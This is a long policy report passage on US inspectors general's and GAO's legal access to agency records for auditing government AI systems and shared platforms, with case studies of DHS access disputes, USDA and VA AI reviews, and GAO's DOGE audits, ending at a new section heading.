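Section 406 of title 5 of the U.S. Code entitles an inspector general to "timely access to all records" and other materials that are available to the agency and relate to the programs the inspector general oversees. For an AI system, these should include the impact assessment, the agency's instructions and thresholds, and any logs the agency's staff can open. An inspector general can also question people under oath and subpoena records from outside the federal government.

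In 2015 the Justice Department's lawyers decided that the law giving inspectors general access to "all records" had exceptions. The deputy attorney general had asked whether the department could lawfully give its inspector general wiretapped conversations, grand jury material and consumer information that the FBI had obtained in intelligence investigations. Other laws restrict who may see each of these, and officials who disclose them unlawfully can face penalties. In their opinion, Department of Justice (2015), the lawyers concluded that the department could share the material for most reviews, but not for those with little or no connection to law enforcement or, for the consumer information, to counterintelligence.

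They reasoned that a general right of access does not override a specific ban on disclosure unless Congress clearly intends it to. This is a standard way to reconcile two laws, but it left the inspector general dependent on the people under review. For example, a government attorney could share grand jury material only if she decided that doing so might help with her own law enforcement duties.

Congress overturned the opinion in December 2016. U.S. Congress' *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016* (2016) gives inspectors general access to their agencies' records "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless a statute names the inspector general and expressly limits that access. Under a separate procedure for grand jury material, the Attorney General can withhold it from another department's inspector general but must explain the refusal to Congress.

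An agency can therefore no longer cite a general privacy law to deny its own inspector general access. An agreement between two agencies should be an even weaker reason, since it isn't a law.

The 2016 act also exempted inspectors general from the computer-matching rules, so they can compare benefit rolls with another agency's records for an audit without a formal matching agreement. The exemption doesn't require the other agency to hand over its records.

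A few agency heads can still stop an inspector general's inquiry. Under section 413 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, the Attorney General may block an audit or investigation by the Justice Department's inspector general to protect certain sensitive information, such as the identity of a confidential source, or to prevent significant harm to the national interest. The Attorney General must give written reasons, which the inspector general sends to Congress within 30 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security has a similar power.

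### Which inspector general can demand the logs?

The Congressional Research Service points out that the Homeland Security inspector general, like most inspectors general, is limited to a single department and can't evaluate any other department's information security.

Suppose that the benefits agency in the earlier example, which stopped a woman's payment after she changed her name, had sent her claim to a model through USAi. Its inspector general and GSA's would have different rights to the evidence:

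| Evidence | Benefits agency's inspector general | GSA's inspector general |
|---|---|---|
| The claim file and final decision | Right of access | Can only ask |
| Prompts and answers that the benefits agency can open | Right of access, while they last | Unclear |
| Records of what GSA's administrators did on the platform | Can only ask | Right of access |
| GSA's tests of the model | Right to whatever GSA shared with the agency | Right of access |
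| The vendor's own records | Can subpoena | Can subpoena |

It is unclear whether GSA's inspector general can obtain the prompts, because GSA stores them but says it doesn't own or manage them. Access under Section 406 depends on whether a record is available to an agency, not on who owns it, so the inspector general could argue that it covers anything GSA staff can open. But the records must also relate to GSA's programs. The inspector general could therefore use the prompts to check whether GSA had protected the logs properly, but probably not to judge whether the benefits agency should have stopped the payment.

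The benefits agency's inspector general would have to ask GSA for the platform's records. GSA must help only "insofar as is practicable", and only if doing so would not violate a statutory restriction or one of GSA's own regulations. The 2016 act did not change this part of the law. Much of the problem that Congress fixed within agencies therefore remains between them, because a law protecting certain records can still keep them from another agency's inspector general.

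An inspector general can't subpoena a federal agency, so if GSA runs the shared platform and has the only copy of the logs, the benefits agency's inspector general can only ask for them. The inspector general could have subpoenaed the logs if the agency had bought the model directly and the vendor had kept them.

If GSA unreasonably refused to provide the records, the inspector general would have to report this to the head of the benefits agency, who has no authority over GSA. Under a 2022 amendment to the U.S. Code, the inspector general must also notify Congress if GSA still hasn't provided them 30 days after that report. If GSA deleted its partners' prompts as quickly as it deletes its own staff's, the logs could be gone before Congress was notified. A careful inspector general would ask GSA on the first day to preserve the logs.

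The two inspectors general could also cooperate, and GSA's inspector general could obtain the platform records and share them with the other. If they disagreed about who should investigate what, either could take the dispute to the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, to which all 70 inspectors general belong. The 2016 act gave the council the job of mediating such disputes but no power to impose a decision.

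Even a single department can have several inspectors general. The Defense Department has one for the whole department and four more for its intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency. At the Treasury, the Internal Revenue Service has its own. Some users of a department-wide platform could therefore have a different inspector general from its operator.

Congress has occasionally let one inspector general oversee a program across agencies. The special inspector general for Afghanistan could audit reconstruction work by any agency, while the Defense Department's inspector general could examine only the military's part. No special inspector general of this kind was operating in July 2026.

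### Safeguards that another agency runs

An inspector general may also want to know whether a system was secure, since a log is poor evidence if an intruder could have altered it. On a shared platform the answer depends partly on the controls that an agency inherits from the provider. If the benefits agency used USAi, the usual process would run roughly as follows:

1. GSA sets up a safeguard, such as the login system, and has assessors test it.
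2. An official at GSA reviews the results, accepts the remaining risk and authorizes the platform.
3. The benefits agency lists the safeguards that its own system needs. It marks some as its own, some as inherited from GSA and some as shared. For logins, GSA might verify each user's identity while the agency decides who gets an account.
4. The benefits agency's assessors test its own safeguards and its part of the shared ones. For the inherited ones, they rely on GSA's test results.
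5. An official at the benefits agency signs an authorization to operate. That official also accepts the risk that GSA's results are wrong or out of date.

The official ends up signing for safeguards that nobody at the benefits agency has tested. This is often sensible, because 40 agencies each testing the same login system would learn little more than one agency testing it well.

The agency's inspector general can fully check steps 3 to 5, including whether anyone read GSA's results, whether those results were recent, and whether the agency closed the accounts of people who had left. For steps 1 and 2, the inspector general has to rely on GSA, GSA's assessors or GSA's inspector general. With Login.gov, 22 agencies relied on false assurance of this kind from GSA.

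Shared safeguards may also fail because each side thinks the other is responsible. GSA could reasonably expect its partners to export any logs they need, while a partner assumed that GSA was keeping them. Both agencies could then pass their own security reviews even though nobody had kept the logs. An inspector general would have to compare both agencies' paperwork to notice the gap, but has a right to only one agency's.

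### The dispute over Homeland Security's databases

Even a clear legal right doesn't guarantee access. On March 2, 2026 Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, wrote to six leaders of congressional committees that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office. Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, attached the letter to one of his own. It lists 11 refusals, nine of them about databases:

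- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had given Cuffari's office access to its main enforcement database for about ten years. It ended that access in November 2025 at the request of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of the department.
- CBP refused direct access to BorderStat, a data warehouse on border crossings and inspections. Cuffari's auditors said they could not judge independently whether its data was complete or reliable.
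- The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) supplied extracts from Secure Flight, its passenger-screening system, but the auditors had no way to validate them.
- CBP offered only predefined extracts from a portal with data on arrests, detentions and releases.

None of the 11 entries describes an AI system, but an auditor would need access to databases like these to check any AI that relied on them. The ICE case also suggests a risk in sharing data. ICE controlled the database but cut off the inspector general's access at CBP's request, perhaps because the database also held CBP's records. If one agency can get another to block access in this way, an auditor may need the consent of every agency whose records are in a shared system.

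The reverse happened with two classified programs run by intelligence agencies outside the department. Both agencies approved access for Cuffari's office, but Homeland Security's own intelligence office refused to give the final briefing, which Cuffari called a formality. One of the refusals held up a review of how the Secret Service handles intelligence about threats, which his office had opened after the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life.

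The department's general counsel, James Percival, had answered Cuffari's complaints in January. According to Cuffari, Percival wanted more justification for each request, based on "six distinct variables", and accused the office of seeking unlimited, real-time access to every system. He also warned of "fishing expeditions". Two days after the March letter, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem denied blocking any investigation and said Cuffari could have access to anything in the department if he provided details.

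In the letter, Cuffari responded to Percival's points, saying that he had never asked for unlimited access and that his office already gave the department the subject, scope and objective of every audit in writing. He would not give more detail about one criminal investigation because the information might reach people connected to the allegations. The department had promised access to a database for that investigation if the Director of National Intelligence authorized it. Cuffari obtained the authorization in September 2025 but still didn't get access.

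The department can reasonably argue that section 406 doesn't require permanent logins, since it guarantees timely access to records and doesn't mention direct access to databases. An extract might satisfy the law in some cases. But the agency decides what goes into an extract, so an auditor who receives only that has the same problem as one whose sample the agency picked. The argument also doesn't cover the cases in which the department provided nothing.

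Cuffari said an inspector general could lawfully be refused access only if a statute expressly limited it or the secretary used the power to protect sensitive information. By his account, Percival cited no such statute, and no secretary had ever formally used that power with him. If Noem had used it, she would have had to give written reasons, and Cuffari would have had to tell the President and Congress whether he agreed. Withholding access without formally using the power had much the same effect on his work but did not trigger those duties.

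Noem had asked Cuffari for a list of all his pending work, including criminal investigations, so she could consider whether to end any of it. Duckworth, a Democratic senator from Illinois, objected that Noem could choose from "a broad range of pretextual options" to halt an investigation. The timing made the request more sensitive. More than 40 Democratic lawmakers had asked Cuffari on February 2 to speed up his reviews of ICE and CBP, after federal officers killed two people in Minneapolis, according to an article posted by Duckworth's office (2026).

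An inspector general who obtains the evidence can still have trouble reporting it. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the department had classified a finding from Cuffari's office about airport screening as Top Secret. Only 13 people could see it, including three members of Congress and two of Cuffari's staff. TSA, which runs the screening, could not see it, and the recommendations remained unresolved.

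### Two reviews of agencies' AI

In 2026 the inspectors general of the Agriculture Department (USDA) and Veterans Affairs (VA) each published a detailed review of AI. Both reviews were inspections, which have less demanding standards for evidence and documentation than audits.

#### Agriculture

The Agriculture Department's 2024 inventory listed 82 AI uses in operation. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, published in May 2026, found that 73 of them, or 89 percent, had gone into operation without an authorization to operate. The department had also failed to record those 73 in its central security tool. Two of the nine authorized uses lacked required documents.

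The inspectors also chose eight uses whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact, and asked for evidence that officials had considered whether they were. Technology officials had not done or documented the required reviews. Because the inspectors picked the eight by judgment instead of at random, the result can't show how common the failure was across all 82. The count of 73 covers every use on the list, so it doesn't have this limitation.

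The list may have been incomplete. The department compiled it once a year by asking the people in charge of each AI use to report it, and the inspectors could not confirm that everyone had. They still found that the department had met the requirement to publish an inventory, because it had published one. The department met four of the seven OMB requirements they reviewed, but missed the deadlines for updating its policies, writing one on generative AI and applying safeguards to high-impact AI.

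A missing authorization means that no official had formally accepted a system's risks, though the system may still have been secure. USDA OIG blamed the department for putting AI adoption ahead of security and governance. The department agreed to all four recommendations. To keep its inventory up to date, it proposed screening every technology purchase for AI with a checklist.

This was a comparatively easy review because the inventory, the security tool and the responsible officials were all in one department. If some of the 82 uses had run on another agency's platform with proper authorizations, the paperwork would have looked better, but the inspectors would have needed that agency's help to check the inherited controls.

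#### Veterans Affairs

VA gives its staff two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which they may use with patient information. In January 2026, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the tools could put patients at risk because clinicians could use the output to support medical decisions. The office issued the warning while its review was still under way, and VA's AI leaders responded by bringing patient safety staff into their planning.

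VA OIG published the full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), in June. The inspectors interviewed leaders and read internal documents, but VA had no way to measure how often clinicians used the tools for patient care. The inspectors instead looked at an application that two employees had built for sharing prompts. They found 135 prompts and classified 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summaries. Staff chose which prompts to share, so the prompts show what some staff wanted the tools to do, but not how many clinicians used them that way.

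VA had not classified either chat tool as high-impact, though it had given that label to Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to medical appointments and drafts notes. Most of the clinical prompts entered into the chat tools had a similar purpose. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected this comparison because a search engine links to existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can end up in a patient's record. The inspectors have the better argument, at least for clinical notes.

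One leader said the official guidance was to avoid unnecessary bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". VA OIG accepted that this was consistent with OMB's instruction to remove barriers to AI, but the same OMB memorandum requires safeguards in proportion to the risk.

The biggest obstacle for an auditor was that VA could not tell which medical records AI had helped to write. The inspectors searched its patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. AI may have caused no harm, or staff may have recorded errors without realizing AI was involved. The official who led AI work at VA's patient safety center told the inspectors, "It's very tricky. We don't have the best answer yet."

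An outside study that the report cites found fabrications in 1.5 percent of the sentences in AI-written clinical notes and rated 44 percent of those fabrications as major. At that rate, about seven sentences in every thousand would contain a major fabrication, and an auditor would have to check roughly 450 random AI-written sentences for a 95 percent chance of finding one. VA's error rate could be higher or lower, but nobody could draw such a sample from its medical records because they don't show which sentences AI wrote.

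VA also shares the safety reporting system with the Pentagon's Defense Health Agency. In 2025 VA's patient safety center wanted to add AI to the list of causes that staff can choose from when they report a problem. VA could not make this small change alone, so the center asked the agency to add it. The center had received no formal decision by the time of the review, although VA now expects the category in a future update.

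The inspectors did not test either chat tool, and VA has since enabled web search in Copilot Chat, so the tool clinicians now use differs from the one in the report. VA's health service accepted two recommendations in full and the other in principle. It set a target of April 2027 for all three, a year and a half after the review began.

The inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves to go through interview transcripts and documents, and checked its output against the originals. This was probably a good way to save time, but if VA's administrators can read Copilot's logs, they might be able to see what the inspectors asked. Inspectors general who use their agencies' shared tools will need to settle who can read their own prompts.

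### Removals, staff and the joint council

Early in his second term, President Trump removed 18 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. He said "some people thought that some were unfair or some were not doing their job" and called the removals "a very standard thing to do". All 18 held posts that the President fills with the Senate's consent. There are now 33 such posts at the departments and larger agencies.

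Several of the removed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal judge agreed that the President had broken the law but did not reinstate them, because he could have removed them again after giving notice. The decision leaves the notice requirement in place but does little to deter a President from ignoring it. According to the Congressional Research Service, it is unclear how *Trump v. Slaughter*, a recent Supreme Court ruling on the President's removal power, affects what Congress could do to protect inspectors general.

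Many inspector general posts stayed vacant through 2025 and 2026, partly because nominations and confirmations were slow. An acting inspector general has the same legal powers as a permanent one, and some staff in these offices told GAO that acting leaders were no less independent. The joint council had earlier argued, however, that a permanent inspector general has more authority to set policy and will inevitably seem more independent. An acting inspector general who hopes for the permanent job also has a reason not to upset the administration. Some offices reportedly now have political appointees in management, a sharp break with past practice.

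The offices also have fewer people. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that promotes effective government, linked shrinking staffs to a sharp fall in the number of reports from some inspectors general in the first half of fiscal year 2026. The government shutdown that began at the start of that period, in October 2025, may explain some of the fall. It forced VA's team to stop work on its AI review for more than three weeks. But smaller offices will probably still have trouble with shared systems, because they have to negotiate with other agencies as well as examine the technology.

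In September 2025 OMB officials decided not to release the joint council's funding, which effectively closed it for more than a month. Its website of inspectors general's reports went offline, along with several offices' own sites and some online forms for reporting fraud. Two Republican senators, Susan Collins and Charles Grassley, wrote to OMB's director, Russell Vought, about the decision, and OMB made funding available in November.

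OMB writes the rules for agencies' AI, and its deputy director for management is also the council's executive chairperson. Most of the council's money comes from the individual inspectors general's offices, which have repeatedly asked Congress to fund the council directly. Direct funding would make the council less dependent on those offices, but OMB would still have to release the money.

The council has critics in Congress too. Its Integrity Committee investigates accusations against inspectors general and their senior staff, and people have long argued over whether its procedures are fair and open enough. GAO studied the Integrity Committee at the request of House Oversight Committee members and recommended in May 2026 that it make its procedures more consistent. Two months later, House Republicans proposed a bill that would abolish the whole council. The complaints about the Integrity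 Committee deserve an answer, but abolishing the council without a replacement would also remove the body that mediates when two inspectors general have a claim to investigate the same shared system.

Both the Biden and Trump administrations have also brought inspectors general into the design of antifraud programs. In March 2026, Trump created an antifraud task force that includes some inspectors general. A House bill, the Fraud Prevention and Accountability Act, would turn the pandemic committee's data operation into a permanent Treasury office and apply its methods to more programs. Inspectors general know a great deal about how people cheat the government, and it's cheaper to stop a fraudulent payment than to recover one. The law forbids agency heads from making inspectors general run programs, but advising on a fraud model could come close to running one. An inspector general who helped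 choose the model's warning signs might later have to investigate why it stopped a legitimate payment.

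## Congress and the Government Accountability Office

In the example of the woman who changed her name, GAO would have a right to the records of GSA's shared platform, while the benefits agency's inspector general could only ask for them. GAO could also demand the claim file from the benefits agency and the outdated record from Social Security, because its access isn't limited to one department. This makes GAO the auditor best placed to follow a decision through a system that several agencies share. But it can't order an agency to comply, and since 2025 several agencies have refused or ignored its requests.

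### GAO's right to records

GAO's right to agency records comes from section 716 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Availability of information and inspection of records*. It authorizes the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to obtain any agency records that GAO needs for its audits. GAO must keep the records as confidential as the agency had to, and its staff face the same penalties as the agency's staff for unlawful disclosure. GAO can subpoena some records from contractors and others outside the government, but it can't subpoena an agency.

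When an agency doesn't produce a record within a reasonable time, GAO can take these steps:

1. The Comptroller General sends the agency head a written demand that gives the legal authority and the reason for it. The agency head has 20 days to respond and must describe any record the agency is withholding and explain why.
2. If GAO still can't inspect the record, it may report the refusal to the President, OMB's director, the Attorney General, the agency head and Congress.
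3. The President or OMB's director then has 20 days to block a lawsuit by certifying that the record is exempt.
4. If neither does so, the Comptroller General may sue the agency head in the federal district court in Washington.

To certify a record, the President or the director must find that one of two Freedom of Information Act exemptions covers it, roughly those for privileged internal documents and law enforcement records, and that disclosure could be expected to "impair substantially the operations of the Government". Neither may delegate the decision, and they must explain it fully to GAO and Congress. GAO also can't sue over records that another statute specifically exempts or over activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence.

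The law enforcement category could cover some AI. An agency might argue that anyone who learned a fraud model's threshold could cheat just below it. That is a good reason not to publish the threshold, but a weaker reason to withhold it from auditors who must keep it confidential.

Another provision, the U.S. Code's *Access to information* (2016), expressly gives GAO access to the records of OMB's regulatory office under the same procedures. OMB's director therefore has a conflict of interest, because he could block a lawsuit over his own staff's records.

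At least 40 days must pass between the formal demand and a lawsuit. GSA keeps its own staff's USAi prompts for less time than that, and section 716 doesn't require an agency to preserve records during a dispute.

### The lawsuit over the energy task force

In 2001 President George W. Bush put Vice President Dick Cheney in charge of a task force on energy policy. The ranking Democrats on two House committees, John Dingell and Henry Waxman, asked GAO to find out whom the task force had met, because they understood that political contributors had attended some of the meetings. Cheney's office supplied documents about costs but would not say who had attended. GAO followed the steps in the statute, and neither Bush nor OMB's director certified the records as exempt. In February 2002 the Comptroller General, David Walker, sued.

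No Comptroller General had used this power since Congress created it in 1980. In *Walker v. Cheney*, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case that December without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the records. He held that Walker lacked standing because he had not suffered the concrete, personal injury that the Constitution requires of anyone who sues in federal court. Walker wanted the records for Congress, so any injury was Congress's, and Bates considered a general loss of information for lawmaking too vague to count.

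Bates also found it significant that no committee had requested or subpoenaed the records and that neither chamber had authorized the suit. Four senators who chaired committees or subcommittees had written to urge Walker to continue, but not on their committees' behalf.

A critique titled *Flaws in the District Court Decision in GAO's Lawsuit Against the Vice President* objected that, by this reasoning, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency could not sue to enforce environmental laws, since the agency's interest in enforcing them is just as "institutional" as GAO's. The comparison is imperfect because the agency usually sues polluters, while Walker was asking a judge to settle a dispute between Congress and the Vice President, which courts prefer to avoid. But the critique was right that the decision left GAO with a right it might be unable to enforce. GAO chose not to appeal, and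 the Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* warned that the ruling could significantly reduce GAO's leverage over the executive branch.

In 2017 Congress amended section 716 to direct courts to recognize the "continuing force and effect" of GAO's authority to obtain records, including by suing. This seems to answer Bates's doubt that a 22-year-old law showed what the current Congress wanted, but it may not answer his constitutional objection. Bates pointed out that the Supreme Court had held that members of Congress lacked standing to challenge the line-item veto, even though a statute expressly let them sue.

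### Four audits of DOGE

The DOGE audits were a good test of GAO's access, because GAO put similar questions to many agencies at about the same time. An executive order in January 2025 directed agency heads to give DOGE full and prompt access to all their unclassified records and systems, and GAO started its audits that March. It published two in April 2026, both with the main title *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), and two more that summer and fall with the main title *DOGE* (2026). More were under way, according to Government Executive's *Treasury missed security controls in giving DOGE system access, GAO finds* (2026).

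| Audit | What GAO obtained | What it could report |
|---|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Board | Access requests, interviews and sign-in logs | No evidence that the DOGE team used the systems in a period of 100 days |
| Treasury's payments bureau | Approvals, logs, a view of the accounts and analysis of a laptop | The bureau had fully implemented 5 of 14 selected controls |
| DOGE personnel | Answers from 15 of 25 agencies, and no documents from the White House | Incomplete figures on positions, training and ethics filings |
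| Six other agencies | Partial information from four agencies | DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, but GAO could not tell how much |

The labor board accepted two GSA employees as its DOGE team on April 16, 2025. The employees asked for access to all seven of the board's human resources systems. The board approved two of the requests, which would have let one of them create accounts and purge documents. Neither employee picked up the laptop they needed. GAO checked this against the sign-in logs for their network accounts and found no sign-ins before the assignment ended on July 25.

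GAO gave a clear answer, but only to a narrow question. A board employee had told Congress that DOGE staff arrived in March 2025 and that data may have been stolen. GAO left that period to the board's inspector general, who was already investigating. GAO also could not verify what access the two employees had been given, because the board had deleted their system accounts in August 2025.

GAO examined Treasury's payments bureau from January 20 to April 11, 2025. The auditors compared the tickets in which officials approved DOGE employees' access with the access their accounts had. One employee could view, copy and print data in three payment systems. For a time, the bureau had also mistakenly given that employee permission to create, change and delete data in one of them, though GAO found no evidence of any changes. An auditor who saw only the approvals could have missed this mistake.

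GAO also found that a DOGE employee had sent unencrypted payment information to another agency's DOGE team without approval. The bureau had not set its security tools to block such a message. GAO rated one of the four areas covered by the 14 controls as fully implemented, two as substantially implemented and one as partially implemented. These ratings are more favorable than the count of five fully implemented controls. Taken literally, they would require at least nine, so GAO probably gave some credit for controls that were partly in place.

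The bureau had carried out none of GAO's six recommendations by September 2026, but only five months had passed. Agencies had implemented 77 percent of GAO's older recommendations within five years, according to GAO's performance report for fiscal year 2025.

The August audit examined DOGE personnel rather than systems. GAO relied largely on court filings and other public sources to identify 206 DOGE personnel who had held positions in the Executive Office of the President. It then asked 25 agencies about any of the 206 who had also worked at those agencies. Nine agencies sent details on 64 people, six said they had none, and ten did not supply the information in time or at all. The White House said its DOGE personnel received the same ethics training as everyone else there, but NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE* reported that the White House gave GAO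 no records to prove it.

The September audit took 18 months and covered the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Education Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), SBA and VA. The first four agencies told GAO which systems their DOGE teams could use. Those systems held personal information, but GAO could not determine who was able to view or change it. SBA and VA did not respond to the questions about access.

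The evidence on safeguards was just as incomplete. Education produced signed security rules for five of its six team members and never answered repeated requests for the sixth. The SEC showed that one member had undergone a background investigation in 2017, but would not confirm that the result was favorable. GAO concluded that Congress and the public "lack assurance" that the six agencies protected their data.

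### What made the difference

GAO had the same legal right in all four audits, so that right doesn't explain the results. Who requested the audits doesn't explain them either, since Democrats in the minority asked for at least three, including the one at the labor board. Lawsuits also don't explain the results, since Treasury was in court over DOGE's access and GAO used sworn statements from those cases as evidence.

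The labor board and Treasury let GAO compare what officials said with what their systems had recorded. In a separate audit, still unfinished in May 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) supplied many documents but refused a walk-through, in which auditors watch staff open the system and show its settings. GAO then asked for screenshots, and HHS's lawyers refused those too, according to a letter from Democrats on the House Education and Workforce Committee. GAO can't tell whether a list of approved users is accurate without seeing the accounts themselves.

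The two more successful audits were also easier, because each covered one organization, a few people and a fixed period of less than four months. Even with full cooperation, GAO would have found it harder to establish what DOGE teams did at six agencies.

Shared systems also affected these audits. The labor board used seven human resources systems, six of which the Interior Department or the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) ran for many agencies. The board's logs could show that its own DOGE team never signed in to its network, but not whether someone at OPM had opened the same personnel records.

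OPM also has a central database of federal employees. In the personnel audit, GAO asked OPM for data from this database to check its findings from other sources. The data could also have filled some of the gaps left by the ten agencies that did not answer, but OPM did not respond. When 25 agencies hold their own records and only 15 answer, GAO can still learn something from those 15. If a single operator held all the records and was as likely to answer as those agencies were, GAO would have a 60 percent chance of getting all of them and would otherwise get none.

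GSA, which runs USAi, was one of the agencies that answered, and it supplied unflattering information. NOTUS reported that GSA's records showed completed records-management training for only three of its 21 DOGE employees.

### The agencies' reasons

**Litigation.** *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reported that CFPB, Education and the SEC cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. HHS worried that what it gave GAO might differ from what it had produced in court, according to the Daily Herald's *Agencies won’t hand over records for an investigation into how DOGE accessed data*. An agency in a lawsuit understandably wants to control what it discloses, since its opponents will read GAO's report. But if it gives GAO and the court different accounts, the auditors and the judge both need to know. Section 716 allows privileged legal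 papers to be withheld through a certification that an agency's own lawyers can't issue.

GAO replied that it had routinely obtained this kind of sensitive information from these and other agencies in other cybersecurity audits, and had protected it. This is a strong answer because the law already provides for GAO to see sensitive records, and therefore makes GAO's staff subject to the agency's penalties.

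CFPB complained that a GAO audit placed "an undue burden on its operations" and said GAO didn't understand how the executive branch manages personnel. Mark Paoletta, a lawyer who had called GAO's requests to OMB burdensome and invasive, made similar complaints about another audit while at CFPB. Section 716 has no exemption for burden, but the objection can be fair, especially when an agency is losing staff. GAO's leaders have told auditors to consider narrowing their requests to reluctant agencies. For AI logs, GAO could often ask for a random sample of a few hundred cases instead of millions of records, as long as it drew the sample itself.

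NOAA's general counsel told GAO that it lacked the statutory authority to audit at the request of a committee's ranking member. A second agency challenged GAO's authority, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*.

NOAA's argument has some basis in the text of section 717, but it is probably wrong. The section requires GAO to evaluate a program when either chamber orders it or a committee with jurisdiction requests it, and a ranking member is not a committee. But it also provides for evaluations on the Comptroller General's own initiative, so GAO can treat a ranking member's letter as a suggestion and start the audit itself. GAO would need a court ruling to establish this, and after *Walker v. Cheney* it might not get one.

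### Do the DOGE audits apply to AI?

These audits concerned payment, personnel and contract systems. None tested whether an agency would let GAO examine an AI model, and the DOGE disputes were unusually political.

GAO has had better access in some audits of AI. The IRS let it examine even AI uses too sensitive for the public inventory. SBA officials answered GAO's questions about the pandemic loan model but ignored its questions about DOGE during much of the same period. Ranking members had requested both audits, so SBA apparently objected more to the subject of DOGE than to the minority's involvement or to technology audits in general.

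It is hard to know how common refusals are because GAO doesn't count how many of its audits run into them. GAO's leaders told staff in May 2026 that they had met "significant access issues" and named OMB, SBA and the Housing, Commerce and Education departments as particularly uncooperative, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026). But GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told NOTUS that "for most of our work, we're getting what we need". Delays also occurred under the Biden administration, whose Education Department regularly held up information until members of Congress intervened.

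Agencies could use all four reasons for refusing just as easily with AI. An agency defending a lawsuit over a benefits model could cite the litigation, and one with a fraud model could cite sensitivity. The legal right of access should also apply to AI, because section 716 covers agency records of any kind, and a prompt log held by an agency is as much a record as a sign-in log.

GAO's right of access may be less clear for test cases. Section 716 lets GAO obtain and inspect records and requires agencies to provide information about their activities. If GAO asked an agency to run the woman's claim through the model again under her old name, the agency could argue that the law doesn't require it to create a record that doesn't exist yet. GAO could reply that the result is information about the agency's activities, but the agency might still refuse, as HHS did when GAO asked to see a screen.

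AI logs are also less conclusive than sign-in records. If an account has no sign-ins, nobody used it to enter the system, but auditors with a complete log of a model's answers may still disagree about how many were wrong. GAO therefore needs more cooperation to reach a conclusion about AI that is as firm as the one it reached at the labor board. It would probably get that cooperation for a tool that summarizes documents, but it should expect more resistance over AI used in immigration enforcement or another program that the White House is defending in court.

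### What committees can do

A congressional committee can subpoena agencies, but GAO can't. The majority party controls this power. Senator Elizabeth Warren's request for an audit of CFPB met with months of refusals. She said Congress should start sending subpoenas, but as a ranking member, she could not send one herself.

Subpoenas are also difficult to enforce against the executive branch. In *Walker v. Cheney*, Judge Bates reviewed two cases from the 1970s in which committees had issued subpoenas and their chambers had backed them in court. In one, a Senate committee wanted President Nixon's tapes, and the appeals court held that the committee hadn't shown the tapes were critical to its work. In the other, over records held by the telephone company AT&T, the judges urged the two sides to negotiate. As of 2002, no court had ordered the executive branch to give Congress a document. In 2008,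 Bates allowed a House committee to sue over its subpoenas to the White House, so a committee probably has a better chance in court than GAO does. A committee can also hold an official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

Hearings are quicker, and minority members can ask questions. In April 2026 Representative Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House education committee, asked Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. to commit to cooperating with GAO's audit of DOGE. Kennedy agreed, according to Rep. Bobby Scott's office (2026). GAO was still trying to resolve the dispute in May. Scott was not the chair, so he could not call Kennedy back to explain the delay and could only write to him.

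Congress can also use its control over spending. Cheney's lawyer told Bates that Congress had "plenty of practical leverage", such as refusing to act on the President's energy proposal until it got the information. Lawmakers already use GAO's work when making spending decisions. After GAO reported that the Navy had started building a frigate before finishing its design, Congress gave the program about $1 billion less than requested. An appropriations law could similarly forbid an agency to expand a shared AI platform until GAO had seen the platform's logs.

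A threat to cut funding works best on programs that the administration wants. The White House would probably give up some records to keep money for an antifraud system it favors. But it might not mind a smaller budget for the CFPB, where it has already fired many of the staff.

Committees have few people who could interpret an AI system's logs. Congress stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and members now rely on GAO for much of this work. In fiscal year 2025, GAO gave members technical assistance, such as data analysis or comments on bills, more than 640 times. A committee could subpoena the logs and ask GAO to interpret them, but the majority issues the subpoenas, so this depends on whether the majority wants the logs examined.

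### What can change in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. The committees whose ranking members requested the DOGE audits will then have Democratic chairs. If those chairs repeat the requests on behalf of their committees, NOAA's objection will no longer apply. This would not affect the agencies' other three objections.

The new majority could also supply the support from Congress that Bates found missing in 2002. A committee could request the records and issue a subpoena, and the House or Senate could authorize GAO to sue. That would give GAO a much better case than Walker had, although a judge could still decide that the injury to Congress was too vague. The process would also take time. In Walker's case, almost 20 months of a 24-month Congress passed between Dingell and Waxman's letter and Bates's ruling.

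GAO may have a new leader by then. Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as Comptroller General ended in December 2025, and GAO still had an acting head, Orice Brown, in October 2026. The President nominates the Comptroller General and the Senate confirms the nominee. A Democratic Senate could reject a nominee who seemed unlikely to press agencies for records, but it could not appoint its own candidate.

Democrats will have less power to change the law. President Trump could veto a bill that strengthened GAO's access, and they would need many Republican votes to override him. Some Republicans may come to see the value of such a bill, because under NOAA's argument an agency could ignore requests from the minority party's ranking members, who will be Republicans from January.

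A subpoena also can't recover what an agency has deleted. The labor board's DOGE accounts were gone eight months before GAO published its audit. Most of the prompts that federal employees typed into USAi in 2025 are probably gone too, unless someone exported them.

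## Classified AI systems

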